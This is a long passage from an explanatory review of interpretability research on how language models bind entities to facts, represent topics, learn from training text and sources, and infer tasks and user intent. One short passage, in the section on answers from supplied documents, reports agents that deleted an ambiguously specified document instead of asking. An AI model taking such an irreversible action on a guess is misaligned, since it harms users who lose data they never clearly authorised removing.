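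The switch rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. It also fell from 100% to 44% when each token was always an entity or always an attribute in training. Architecture mattered much less, and a plain feed-forward network with no attention also reached 100%. On a related task about abstract patterns, networks with little variety in their training data first learned a statistical shortcut that gave correct answers, and developed a more abstract mechanism only much later. These experiments explain why binding appears, but all the binding prompts had two pairs, so the results can't explain why binding breaks down in longer lists.

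### Long lists and rival entries

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many entity-fact pairs a model can handle before its accuracy falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Among open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the median was 3 pairs for those built with pre-2023 methods and 16 for those built with newer methods. Size alone did not help the older Pythia models, which stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

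Shorter lists still cause some errors. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs followed by 64 random tokens. Qwen2.5-14B answered wrongly 2.1% of the time and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 5.7%, but most of the other models made far more errors. When models answered wrongly, a linear probe recovered the correct pairing about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. In a similar test with six pairs, steering the hidden state towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, although it also made some correct answers wrong. Some errors therefore occur after the model has computed the right pairing.

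A model is more likely to make a mistake when a question needs several lookups. If each lookup succeeds 95% of the time, a model gets 20 in a row right only 36% of the time. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on single lookups among distractors fell from 96% to 63% as the text grew longer. When the model had to retrieve several values and get all of them right, its accuracy fell from over 90% to zero between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

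A prompt's length may by itself do little harm to a model's ability to recall which fact belongs to which entity. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in different kinds of text. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When similar statements about codes replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. In shorter texts, codes for other things had little effect.

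This result is better evidence of how models handle contradictory text than of binding failures. If a prompt gives the river several codes and doesn't mark one as correct, even a perfect reader could only guess which one the experimenter had in mind. The longest prompts contained about 50 rival codes on average.

MRCR, a benchmark of long conversations, is a fairer test of whether a model can tell similar items apart. The user makes the same request several times, and the model must reproduce one particular response (*Distractor-Aware Truncation*, 2026). *LongForge* (2026) tested eight versions of Qwen3.5-4B, each trained on different data. In about 256,000 tokens, the best version scored 32% with two identical requests, 21% with four and 15% with eight. The baseline in *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which uses a much larger model, scored 76%, though the lengths may not be comparable.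 By contrast, recent models have largely mastered finding a single distinctive item in a long text, according to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026).

### Two entities on one token

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) also found that Qwen3-32B uses some decodable information about an entity for one kind of question but not another. When a prompt describes Alice and then Bob, the tokens about Bob also encode a copy of Alice's traits, in different directions from Bob's own, and a probe can read it. The model uses this copy to work out who came after Alice. But when asked for the name of the tall character, it relies on the tokens about Alice, and patching the copy has no effect.

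This may explain why many models struggle with "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model has to link each object to two people and two actions at once. Qwen3-32B did little better than chance when asked who did what, and much larger open models often failed. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded even with the original wording, so findings about binding in small open models may not carry over to the strongest current models.

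### Entities that change

A prompt may also change what is true of an entity. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used stories about seven boxes, with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". At the end of the prompt, probes on CodeLlama-13B could locate the objects mentioned less than 30% of the time. Other probes, which tested only whether an object was in the box the question was about, were right nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%). The model apparently gathers the relevant facts once the question specifies a box, rather than updating the contents of every box as it reads.

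It handles removal with a shortcut. "Remove the jar from Box 2" puts a tag on "jar" that makes the model less likely to name a jar in any box. When the researchers erased the tag at the word "jar", the jar reappeared in the answer, whereas erasing the same information at the box number had no effect. The shortcut works when there is only one jar, as in the original benchmark. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote stories in which it should fail, and counted how often the models wrongly left the object out:

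| Story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Remove a pill from one box when another box also has one | 56% | 27% |
| Remove a peach, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag corrected 59 to 74% of the failures in the first two kinds of story. Llama-3.1-70B also became less reliable as changes accumulated. With two worked examples in the prompt, it listed a box's contents correctly 91% of the time after one change to that box and 57% after seven. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones probably do better, but the same kinds of story can be used to test them.

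### Answers from a supplied document

When a user supplies a document, the model no longer has to rely on facts stored in its weights, but it still has to find the right entry. If it confuses two entries, it may give a value that is in the document but belongs to a different entity. Checking only that the answer appears in the text would miss this error, so a check also has to confirm that the value belongs to the right entity.

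The risk depends less on the document's length than on how many similar entries it contains. A long report that mentions one contract date may be easier than a short table with 40 of them. A document that contains both an old and a new value for the same thing needs to show which one is current. Liu recommends removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before the text reaches the model. Given the results on multiple lookups, it may also help to ask for only a few values at a time. Given the results on the box stories, it may help to state the current situation when a document records a series of changes.

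Binding mistakes matter more when a model acts on what it finds. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes agents that always chose the right tool but sometimes applied it to the wrong thing, for example by emailing the wrong Alex. In some tests, several old documents fitted the user's request equally well, and the agents picked one and deleted it. Better binding would not have helped there, because the request didn't say which document to delete and the agents needed to ask.

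## Does a model sort prompts and training text by topic?

A topic is a property of a whole text, while entities and relations are tied to particular words in it. "What currency is used in Japan?" is a question about economics, although none of its words means "economics". A model might sort the prompts it answers by topic, or it might sort the documents it was trained on. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt but change during training.

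### Clusters of school subjects

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, gave a model exam questions from 14 high-school subjects and plotted its hidden states on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar states close together. Each subject formed its own cluster at all three depths in the model that they show.

Each prompt first introduced its multiple-choice questions as "about high school biology" or another subject, so the model did not have to work out the subject. The clusters were already there at layer 2, as one would expect if they mostly reflected the wording.

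Roh and colleagues also tested which parts of the hidden state the models' accuracy depends on. They set a single number in it to zero at every layer, gave the model 50 questions in each of 57 subjects, and repeated this for every number. Zeroing most of the numbers made almost no difference. But zeroing the most damaging one for each subject reduced average accuracy from 57% to 42% for Gemma-2-2b-it and from 73% to 22% for Qwen3-8B, which is slightly worse than guessing among four options.

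Few of these important numbers seem specific to a subject. The researchers could find most of them by looking for the numbers with the largest average size on a subject's questions. In Gemma, the ten largest for biology and the ten largest for mathematics share eight numbers. The top number in both lists is extremely large at the marker that opens every text, and it also responds to words such as "biology", "mathematics" and "school". Other shared numbers respond to "the" and "is", or to "Answer" and "questions". One of the two numbers found only in the biology list responds to "ATP" and "phosphorylation".

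In a control experiment, zeroing the fifth-largest number for the subject under test lowered Gemma's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while zeroing the fifth-largest number for a different subject lowered it by 1.9. So the numbers are somewhat specialised by subject, but roughly half of the damage also occurs when the wrong subject's number is zeroed. With 50 questions per subject, the gap is less than one question, though averaging over 57 subjects makes it more reliable than a gap that small would be in a single subject.

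The researchers also raised Gemma's accuracy by 3.1 points on average by steering only the largest numbers, compared with 1.5 points when they steered the whole hidden state. This is not evidence about topics, because their steering direction came from the difference between questions the model had answered correctly and incorrectly within a subject. They also reported the best result over many settings.

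Texts on different subjects also differ in ways that can be detected without a language model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, counted grammatical features in published collections of prompts. Adjectives make up 11% of the words in a medical collection and 6% in a business one, while direct objects are about three times as common in the business prompts. They also trained classifiers to sort prompts into business, medicine, coding, finance and creative writing, and tested them across collections. Classifiers that used only structural features reached an F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.20 for chance. Those that used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers a small separate network produces to summarise a text's meaning, reached 0.74.

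Testing across collections matters because a classifier can otherwise succeed by recognising a collection's style. In this data, a model wrote the medical prompts and ordinary users published the business ones. Clusters of hidden states may likewise separate by format or origin as well as by subject.

Even a clean set of clusters would not show that the model uses a topic label. If you plot cities by latitude and longitude, cities in the same country will lie close together, although the data has no column for countries. Similarly, a model that keeps track of the words in a text will tend to give texts on the same topic similar hidden states. A researcher could then decode the topic from those states, but later layers may use only the information about the words.

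A model can name a topic on request. Li, Abaskohi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models*, prompted small language models for a one-word theme for each document and recorded the probabilities of about 2,000 possible answers. For a post about a rumoured transfer of the ice hockey player Lindros, the likely answers included "hockey", a word the post didn't use. However, the researchers had to train a separate program on these probabilities to get a fixed set of topics and the share of each topic in each document.

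### A category that some tasks bypass

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* directly tested when Claude uses a category that applies to a whole passage. The category was the passage's language, which is not a topic but raises the same issue. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage that never mentioned its language, followed by one of several tasks. They then used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, to replace "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states of the question.

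| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The answers to other questions that relied on the language changed too. The word for "hello" went from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro went from the peseta to the franc. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two kinds of task on nearly every trial and had little effect on the other two.

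The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks, although the label mattered in only two of them.

Anthropic attributes the difference to practice, since the model continued text throughout its basic training. The design of the experiment also suggests a simpler reason. The swap changed the hidden states of the question but not those of the passage, so the model could still draw on the Spanish words through attention. It could use those words to continue a Spanish sentence, and it could notice a French sentence by comparing it with the next one, but naming an author requires a representation of the language as a whole.

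Some information appears in the lens only when a task requires it. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how many characters were in a line. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not move the line breaks when Claude continued the text.

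*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the lens to open models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. In Ouro-2.6B, the language of a passage was easier to read with the lens when the task required it. In a version trained further on reasoning, the task's requirements made no difference.

Next-word prediction sometimes depends on a text's topic. When the researchers removed the most active lens directions while Claude processed ordinary documents, most of its next-word predictions changed little. Among the examples that did change, one depended on the topic of a clinical paper and another on the historical setting of a speech. Claude still predicted a plausible word, but it was generic and ignored the context. Because these examples were selected, they show that topic can guide a prediction but not how often it does.

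### Topic as a hidden cause

A model might also treat the topic as uncertain and infer it gradually from the words, instead of choosing a label. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed this to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Training documents tend to stay on one subject, so a model that infers the subject will predict later words better. Given a prompt with several examples, the model would infer what they have in common in the same way. Xie and colleagues trained small transformers and an older type of network on artificial documents that each stayed on one subject. Both types learned to use examples in the prompt, so the behaviour doesn't depend on attention.

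Bayes' rule says how the inference should go. If $P(z)$ is the probability of topic $z$ before reading, then after the words $w_1, \dots, w_t$ it becomes

$$P(z \mid w_1, \dots, w_t) = \frac{P(z)\prod_i P(w_i \mid z)}{\sum_y P(y)\prod_i P(w_i \mid y)}.$$

Suppose there are only two topics, equally common, and three words:

| Word | Probability in texts about finance | Probability in texts about rivers |
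|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| loan | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| fish | 0.1 | 0.5 |

After "bank", both topics are equally likely. "Loan" is five times as common in finance, so after "bank loan" the probability of finance is 5/6, or 83%. The model can predict the next word without classifying the text as finance, by averaging the two columns using these probabilities as weights. "Loan" gets 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.43, and "fish" gets 0.17.

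But a much simpler method gives almost the same answer. It knows nothing about topics and just counts the words so far, adding one to each count so that no word has a probability of zero. After "bank loan":

| Next word | Inferring the topic | Counting words |
|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| loan | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| fish | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied which of these methods a network learns. They trained one-layer transformers on artificial documents with a vocabulary of 64 words. With 32 training topics, the network's predictions matched those of the topic method, and on documents from a new topic they were worse than treating all words as equally likely. With 8,192 training topics, the network's predictions matched those of the counting method, which works equally well on new topics.

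With many topics, networks learn to count first and switch to the stored topics once the training tokens clearly outnumber the values needed to describe the topics. For 8,192 topics and 64 words, that is about 524,000 values. In this setting, a model's ability to adapt to a subject is therefore weak evidence that it has learned a set of subjects. These documents lacked the grammar and word order of real text, and a large model may well combine both methods.

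*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian view by treating examples in a prompt and steering as two ways of shifting the same beliefs about hidden concepts. But Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models break a rule that Bayesian inference must obey. When the order of the data carries no information, a model's forecast should not change on average when the model generates more data itself, because its own output is not new evidence. For example, if a model gives "loan" a probability of 43%, then writes one more word and forecasts again, the new forecast may be higher or lower, but it should average 43% over all the words the model might have written.

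In three experiments, Falck and colleagues found violations of this rule, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. These results rule out exact Bayesian inference in the cases they tested, but a model could still infer topics approximately while breaking the rule.

Even a perfect fit would only describe how predictions depend on the words. The formula contains a variable for the topic, but the network could reach the same probabilities without one. There is some evidence from inside the network, though. Cagnetta and Christensen cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who found that transformers encode such beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read. The Jacobian lens hints at something similar in Claude. After the single word "shark", it showed "whale", "ocean" and "submarine", and after a list of eight animals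 it showed mostly animals. This looks like the set of possible themes narrowing, but the lens output doesn't show that Claude used Bayes' rule to narrow it.

### What a training step does with a document

Suppose that the training data contains the sentence "The currency of Japan is the yen". A training step processes it roughly as follows:

1. The software splits the sentence into tokens and combines it with other text. In experiments by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, each step covered about 2 million tokens.
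2. At each position, the model predicts the next token. Before "yen", it might give "yen" a probability of 20%.
3. The software calculates the error as $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$. At a probability of 90%, the error would be only 0.1.
4. It works out how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

Leaving out some refinements, the last step is

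$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ is the average error and $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate, at most 0.0003 in these experiments. The next time the model sees a similar sentence, "yen" will probably be slightly more likely.

The software then moves on to other text, leaving only a tiny change to weights that the model also uses for everything else. It does not file the sentence under "economics" or "Japan", and the model keeps no separate copy of it. A model can still memorise a passage, especially one that appears many times in the data. It reproduces such a passage without looking up a stored document, because its weights make each successive word very likely.

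The subject of a document affects which weights change most. In a feed-forward part, the correction to the list of numbers stored for a pattern is proportional to how strongly that pattern is active, so a document that never activates the pattern doesn't change its list. Documents about currencies activate many of the same patterns and therefore tend to change the same weights. This is the closest ordinary training comes to sorting text by topic, but the groups of weights for different topics overlap and have no labels.

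People, however, do sort training text. The web pages that Fan and colleagues used came with scores for educational value, produced with the help of another model, and the dataset's creators had discarded low-scoring pages. Fan and colleagues then used separate classifiers to assign each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The model never sees these labels in normal training.

### Repetition and varied wording

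A single training step changes the weights so little that a model usually has to be trained on a fact many times to learn it. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that how often a fact appears in training affects how well a model learns it, as *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) notes.

Repeating the same sentence is not enough for a model to answer questions about the facts in it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce it but mostly failed to answer questions about the person, even after training on questions about other people. When the same facts appeared in several wordings and orders, the models could usually answer.

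Their probes suggest why. With one fixed wording, a model can learn to produce a birthplace from the sentence that always comes before it. Varied wording makes that unreliable, so the model learns to connect the birthplace to the person's name. According to the experiments on how models retrieve facts, recall also begins at the name when someone asks a question.

Zucchet and colleagues (2025) followed this process over time in *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?*, also using invented biographies. The models first learned general patterns, such as which answers are common. Their performance then plateaued while they developed a mechanism for recall, and they learned facts about individuals only after that. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Repetition therefore strengthens a particular fact and also helps the model develop a way of retrieving facts at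 all.

### Does the source matter?

*Learning with Confidence* (2025) points out that ordinary training treats all examples with the same default confidence, set by the learning rate, unless someone annotates them. Training therefore treats an encyclopedia and a joke alike, though a model could still learn to respond differently to different sources.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random strings and gave Pythia-2.8B short statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement carried one of two tags, which were also random strings. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, while those with the second never did. For example, if the statement about xyz had the first tag,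 the correct answer to a question about what xyz did was "queen".

A second round of training used new statements, each with one tag or the other, and no questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new strings more accurately when they had been introduced in statements with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round rewarded this, so the first round must have changed how the model learned from each tag. The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

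When the researchers asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable first tag. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model relied on the first tag, and the researchers could not explain it. The model did very poorly on these direct questions when the person's name came before the string, as the reversal curse would predict.

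A model can learn from a source even when it recognises that the source is unreliable. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents containing false claims, with a notice at the top saying that the document was synthetic and false. When asked about such documents, the models easily identified them as untrustworthy. Training on them still made the models more likely to treat the claims as true, although the notices weakened the effect. This makes sense because, to reduce its training error, a model has to predict the text below the notice whether or not that text is true.

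A web address is a more natural sign of where a document comes from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that places the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the model also works without it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average test score of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic and quality gave no noticeable benefit.

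Fan and colleagues found that those labels had been too coarse. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with different labels in front of the documents:

| Label before each document | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, 24 categories each | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, described freely | 47.3 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 |
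| Quality, much finer scale | 47.3 |
| Web address | 47.7 |

The final differences are small, but models with the finer labels also reached the standard score sooner. Coarse topics don't help, probably because a model can infer them from the first few sentences. In Cagnetta and Christensen's artificial documents, the number of words needed to identify a topic grew only logarithmically with the number of topics, so choosing among 24 should take few words.

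In another version, Fan and colleagues placed the label after the document and trained the model to predict it. When the labels were free-form descriptions of topic and format, this model matched the standard score after 80 billion tokens. This training taught the model to sort documents by topic because it scored the model on doing so.

They also trained probes to recognise 20 topics from the hidden states of different models. Topic was easier to decode in models trained with labels before each document, and slightly easier still when the labels were detailed. The probes had three layers and could learn part of the task themselves, but this applies to all the models, so the comparison is still useful. It shows that labels changed what probes could decode, but not that better topic information caused the higher scores.

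The end of a web address often summarises the page and so gives away words that are about to appear, which means the gains from web addresses don't show that a model trusts some sites more than others. Much of the model's attention to an address went to "https://", which carries no information about the page and gave no benefit by itself, so attention doesn't reliably show what helps. In news text, *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about where an article came from. The web address probably contributed most of this benefit, partly because it can reveal the country, which helps when the right answer differs by country.

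When a prompt names its sources, models favour some over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting statements from invented sources. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the statement from the less favoured source could reverse the preference. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but not using that judgement in the answer. Repetition is a practical problem for anyone who supplies a model with search results, because several pages that copy the same rumour may outweigh one official statement.

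## Does a model work out what the user wants?

Suppose a café owner writes to a model, "Put the prices on this menu into yen and email it to the printer." An intent detector might label this message "currency conversion". When people say that a model understood what the owner wanted, they may mean any of four things:

- It identified the task, which is to convert the prices.
- It grasped the purpose, which is probably a menu for Japanese visitors, though the owner doesn't say so.
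- It registered the abilities needed, such as looking up an exchange rate, doing arithmetic and sending an email.
- It judged whether the request is harmful.

A model can get some of these right and others wrong. For example, a model that gives every price to two decimal places has done the task but missed its purpose, because yen prices have no decimals.

### Transplanting a task

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model continues with "Yellow". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson tested whether the model condenses the examples into a single hidden state in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the hidden state at the final arrow in a middle layer. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and overwrote the hidden state at the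 arrow with the saved one. The saved state couldn't contain the answer because it came from a prompt without "Corn".

On 18 simple tasks, the models kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in view. With neither the examples nor the saved state, they reached only 10 to 20%. Hendel and colleagues called the saved state a task vector. The Entity Lens also uses a "task vector", but researchers have to train it, whereas the model computes this one itself. The vector could override examples in the prompt. When the examples asked for the last item of a list but the vector came from a task asking for the first, LLaMA models returned the first item 78% of the time.

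Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
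4. They selected the heads with the largest effects across tasks, ten in the case of GPT-J, and added up their averages.

The sum is the function vector for task $t$,

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t},$$

where $A$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on that task. Adding this vector about a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, with no examples in the prompt. For Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8% to 84%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples.

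The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After text such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never produced the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 68% of the time. Adding the vector in late layers had almost no effect, so it seems to trigger later computation rather than supply answers directly. This differs from the constant $b$ in the affine maps for relations, which shifts the final output towards a kind of answer.

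### How the model builds the vector

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how several examples produce one vector. They let the last token attend only to the question and a single example, recorded the resulting vector $v_i$, and repeated this for each example. The vector for the full prompt was close to a weighted sum,

$$v \approx \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

In Gemma-2-2B, this sum accounted for at least 87% of the variation in the full vector and recovered most of its effect on the model's answers.

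The weights partly reflect how informative each example is. "Sheep → sheep" could mean "make it plural" or "repeat the word", while "cat → cats" rules out repetition. In prompts that mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This preference was stronger when later examples could use information from earlier ones, which suggests that an example's weight depends partly on which ambiguities the others leave unresolved.

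Researchers can decode a task from the hidden states of many more tokens than they can transfer it from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined the tokens that all its prompts shared, such as the "Q" before each question. A linear probe on almost any of these tokens could tell which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. But in the Gemma 3 models, only the hidden state at the colon just before the answer reliably made the model perform the task when inserted into a new prompt.

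Some tasks did not fit into one vector. On two counting tasks, a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector triggered only the first. The researchers transplanted one hidden state at a time, so they would have missed a task that the model spreads over several tokens or layers.

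### Instructions and rewordings

Users usually describe a task instead of giving examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". These vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But they came mostly from different attention heads than the ones that respond to examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. So the model doesn't seem to turn both kinds of prompt into one common representation of the task. Adding the instruction and example vectors together worked better than adding either alone, although in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

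A task representation should also work across different wordings. Nadaf (*Steerable but Not Decodable*, 2026) extracted vectors with one wording, such as "The opposite of X is", and added them to prompts with another, such as "antonym(X) =". In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for capital cities was about as effective with a new wording (63%) as with the original (67%). The largest drop was in translation into Spanish, from 83% to 66%. However, each wording contained a cue to the task, such as "antonym" or "capital", so the vector didn't have to convey the task alone. Todd and colleagues' results in ordinary sentences are better evidence that a vector can do so.

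Nadaf also found that adding a vector could produce the right answer in cases where the answer was not readable from the unmodified model's hidden states. For capitals, accuracy with the vector reached 88% in Llama-3.1-8B, but reading the hidden states with the output matrix put the right word in the top ten at most 6% of the time. The scoring may explain some of this gap, because a generated answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the readout covered only the next one. A more flexible probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases of this kind.

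Researchers still disagree about which internal activity counts as a task vector. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes the usual extraction methods as largely ad hoc, because researchers try a few layers or components and judge each mainly by what happens when they intervene on it. This can find a vector that is enough to trigger a task, but the model may also do the task in other ways.

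### Same intent, same answers

It is possible to test whether a model follows a user's intent without looking inside it. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, define intent comprehension by how answers change. Let $\tau(p)$ be the intent of prompt $p$, and let $\pi(\cdot \mid p)$ be the probabilities of the model's possible answers to it. The model comprehends intent if, for every pair of prompts,

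$$\tau(p) = \tau(p') \iff \pi(\cdot \mid p) = \pi(\cdot \mid p').$$

If a model works out what the user wants, its answers should change when the user wants something different, but not when the same request is reworded. The answers needn't be correct, since a model with outdated economic data can understand a question perfectly and still give an outdated figure.

No real model is likely to meet this standard exactly, so Kunievsky and Evans measure how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from intent, from wording and from chance. Suppose that two people with different incomes ask how much to save each month, each in two wordings, and the model's average answers are:

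| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 150 | 250 | 200 |
| Higher income | 350 | 450 | 400 |

The income averages are 100 above and below the overall average of 300, which gives a variance of $100^2 = 10{,}000$. Within each income, the averages for the two wordings are 50 above and below that income's average, which gives $50^2 = 2{,}500$. If repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 7,500, the total is 20,000. Intent then accounts for 50% of the variation, wording for 12.5% and chance for 37.5%.

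The experiment used 24 estimation questions about topics like health, travel and personal finance. Each had 12 versions with different details and 10 wordings, which the researchers produced by translating the question through several languages and back into English. Five models gave about 1.8 million answers in total. Intent accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in answers from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and roughly 50% for Llama 70B and Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion. In the small models, most of the remaining variation was chance. The larger models responded more to intent but also more to wording.

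A score of 50% does not mean a model understood half of the requests. The questions were open-ended, so some random variation is reasonable, and the score would rise if the incomes in the example were further apart. Comparing models is more informative because they all answered the same questions. "Intent" here means the details of an explicit request, so the test doesn't show whether a model can work out a purpose that the user leaves unsaid.

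### Praise or criticism?

Someone who shows a friend a birdhouse they built may want congratulations or a list of its faults. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether models distinguish these purposes. Both versions of a message ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now.", and an earlier clause set the purpose. In one version the sender was proud of the work and rarely shared any, and in the other they asked for blunt criticism.

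Kwon trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the model's reply and tested them on phrasings absent from the training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe at the best layer reached an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.48 for a bag-of-words classifier. At layer 6 of 36, the probe reached only 0.74, so most of the information became readable after further processing. Probes on five other models with 4 to 14 billion parameters also reached 1.00. For two of the models, probes on versions not trained for conversation reached 0.99, so pretraining seems to be enough for this distinction.

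The probe may have detected only whether a message contained an instruction, because "be blunt" is an instruction and being proud is not. Kwon therefore tested probes on messages in which senders explicitly asked for either celebration or criticism. The probes still scored 0.90 to 1.00 across four models, compared with 0.69 for word counts.

Results were weaker when the sender only implied the purpose, for instance by calling the object a birthday present or a portfolio piece. The probes scored 0.87 to 0.95, and a classifier using word counts scored up to 0.65. Messages about birthday presents also sound warmer than messages about portfolios, so the probes might have detected warmth instead of purpose. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, its accuracy was 0.83 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe therefore detects more than warmth, but the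 evidence that Llama has a general representation of implied purpose is weak.

The models did not always act on the purpose that the probe could read. Kwon counted how often they simply acknowledged the work when the sender had not asked for feedback, then steered them along the probe's direction in a later layer:

| Model | Acknowledged without feedback | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
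| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Kwon counts the first three models as failing to act on the purpose, but they evidently made some use of it. They offered feedback in 68 to 80% of cases when the sender had asked for it, and in 35 to 43% when the sender had not.

Random directions of the same size did not reproduce the effect of steering in the two Qwen models, but it is less clear what steering changed. Steering also suppressed feedback that senders had explicitly requested, which fell from about 80% to around 10% in the Qwen models. It could have done this either by making the model represent the sender as wanting praise or by making the model less likely to give feedback at all. Kwon favours the first explanation because the steering direction is nearly at right angles to one that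 predicts feedback. This is some evidence, but the feedback direction came from a small and unbalanced set of replies.

In Qwen2.5-3B, a prompt that stated the purpose worked almost as well as steering, raising acknowledgment from 65% to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%, apparently because the model treated it as encouragement to help.

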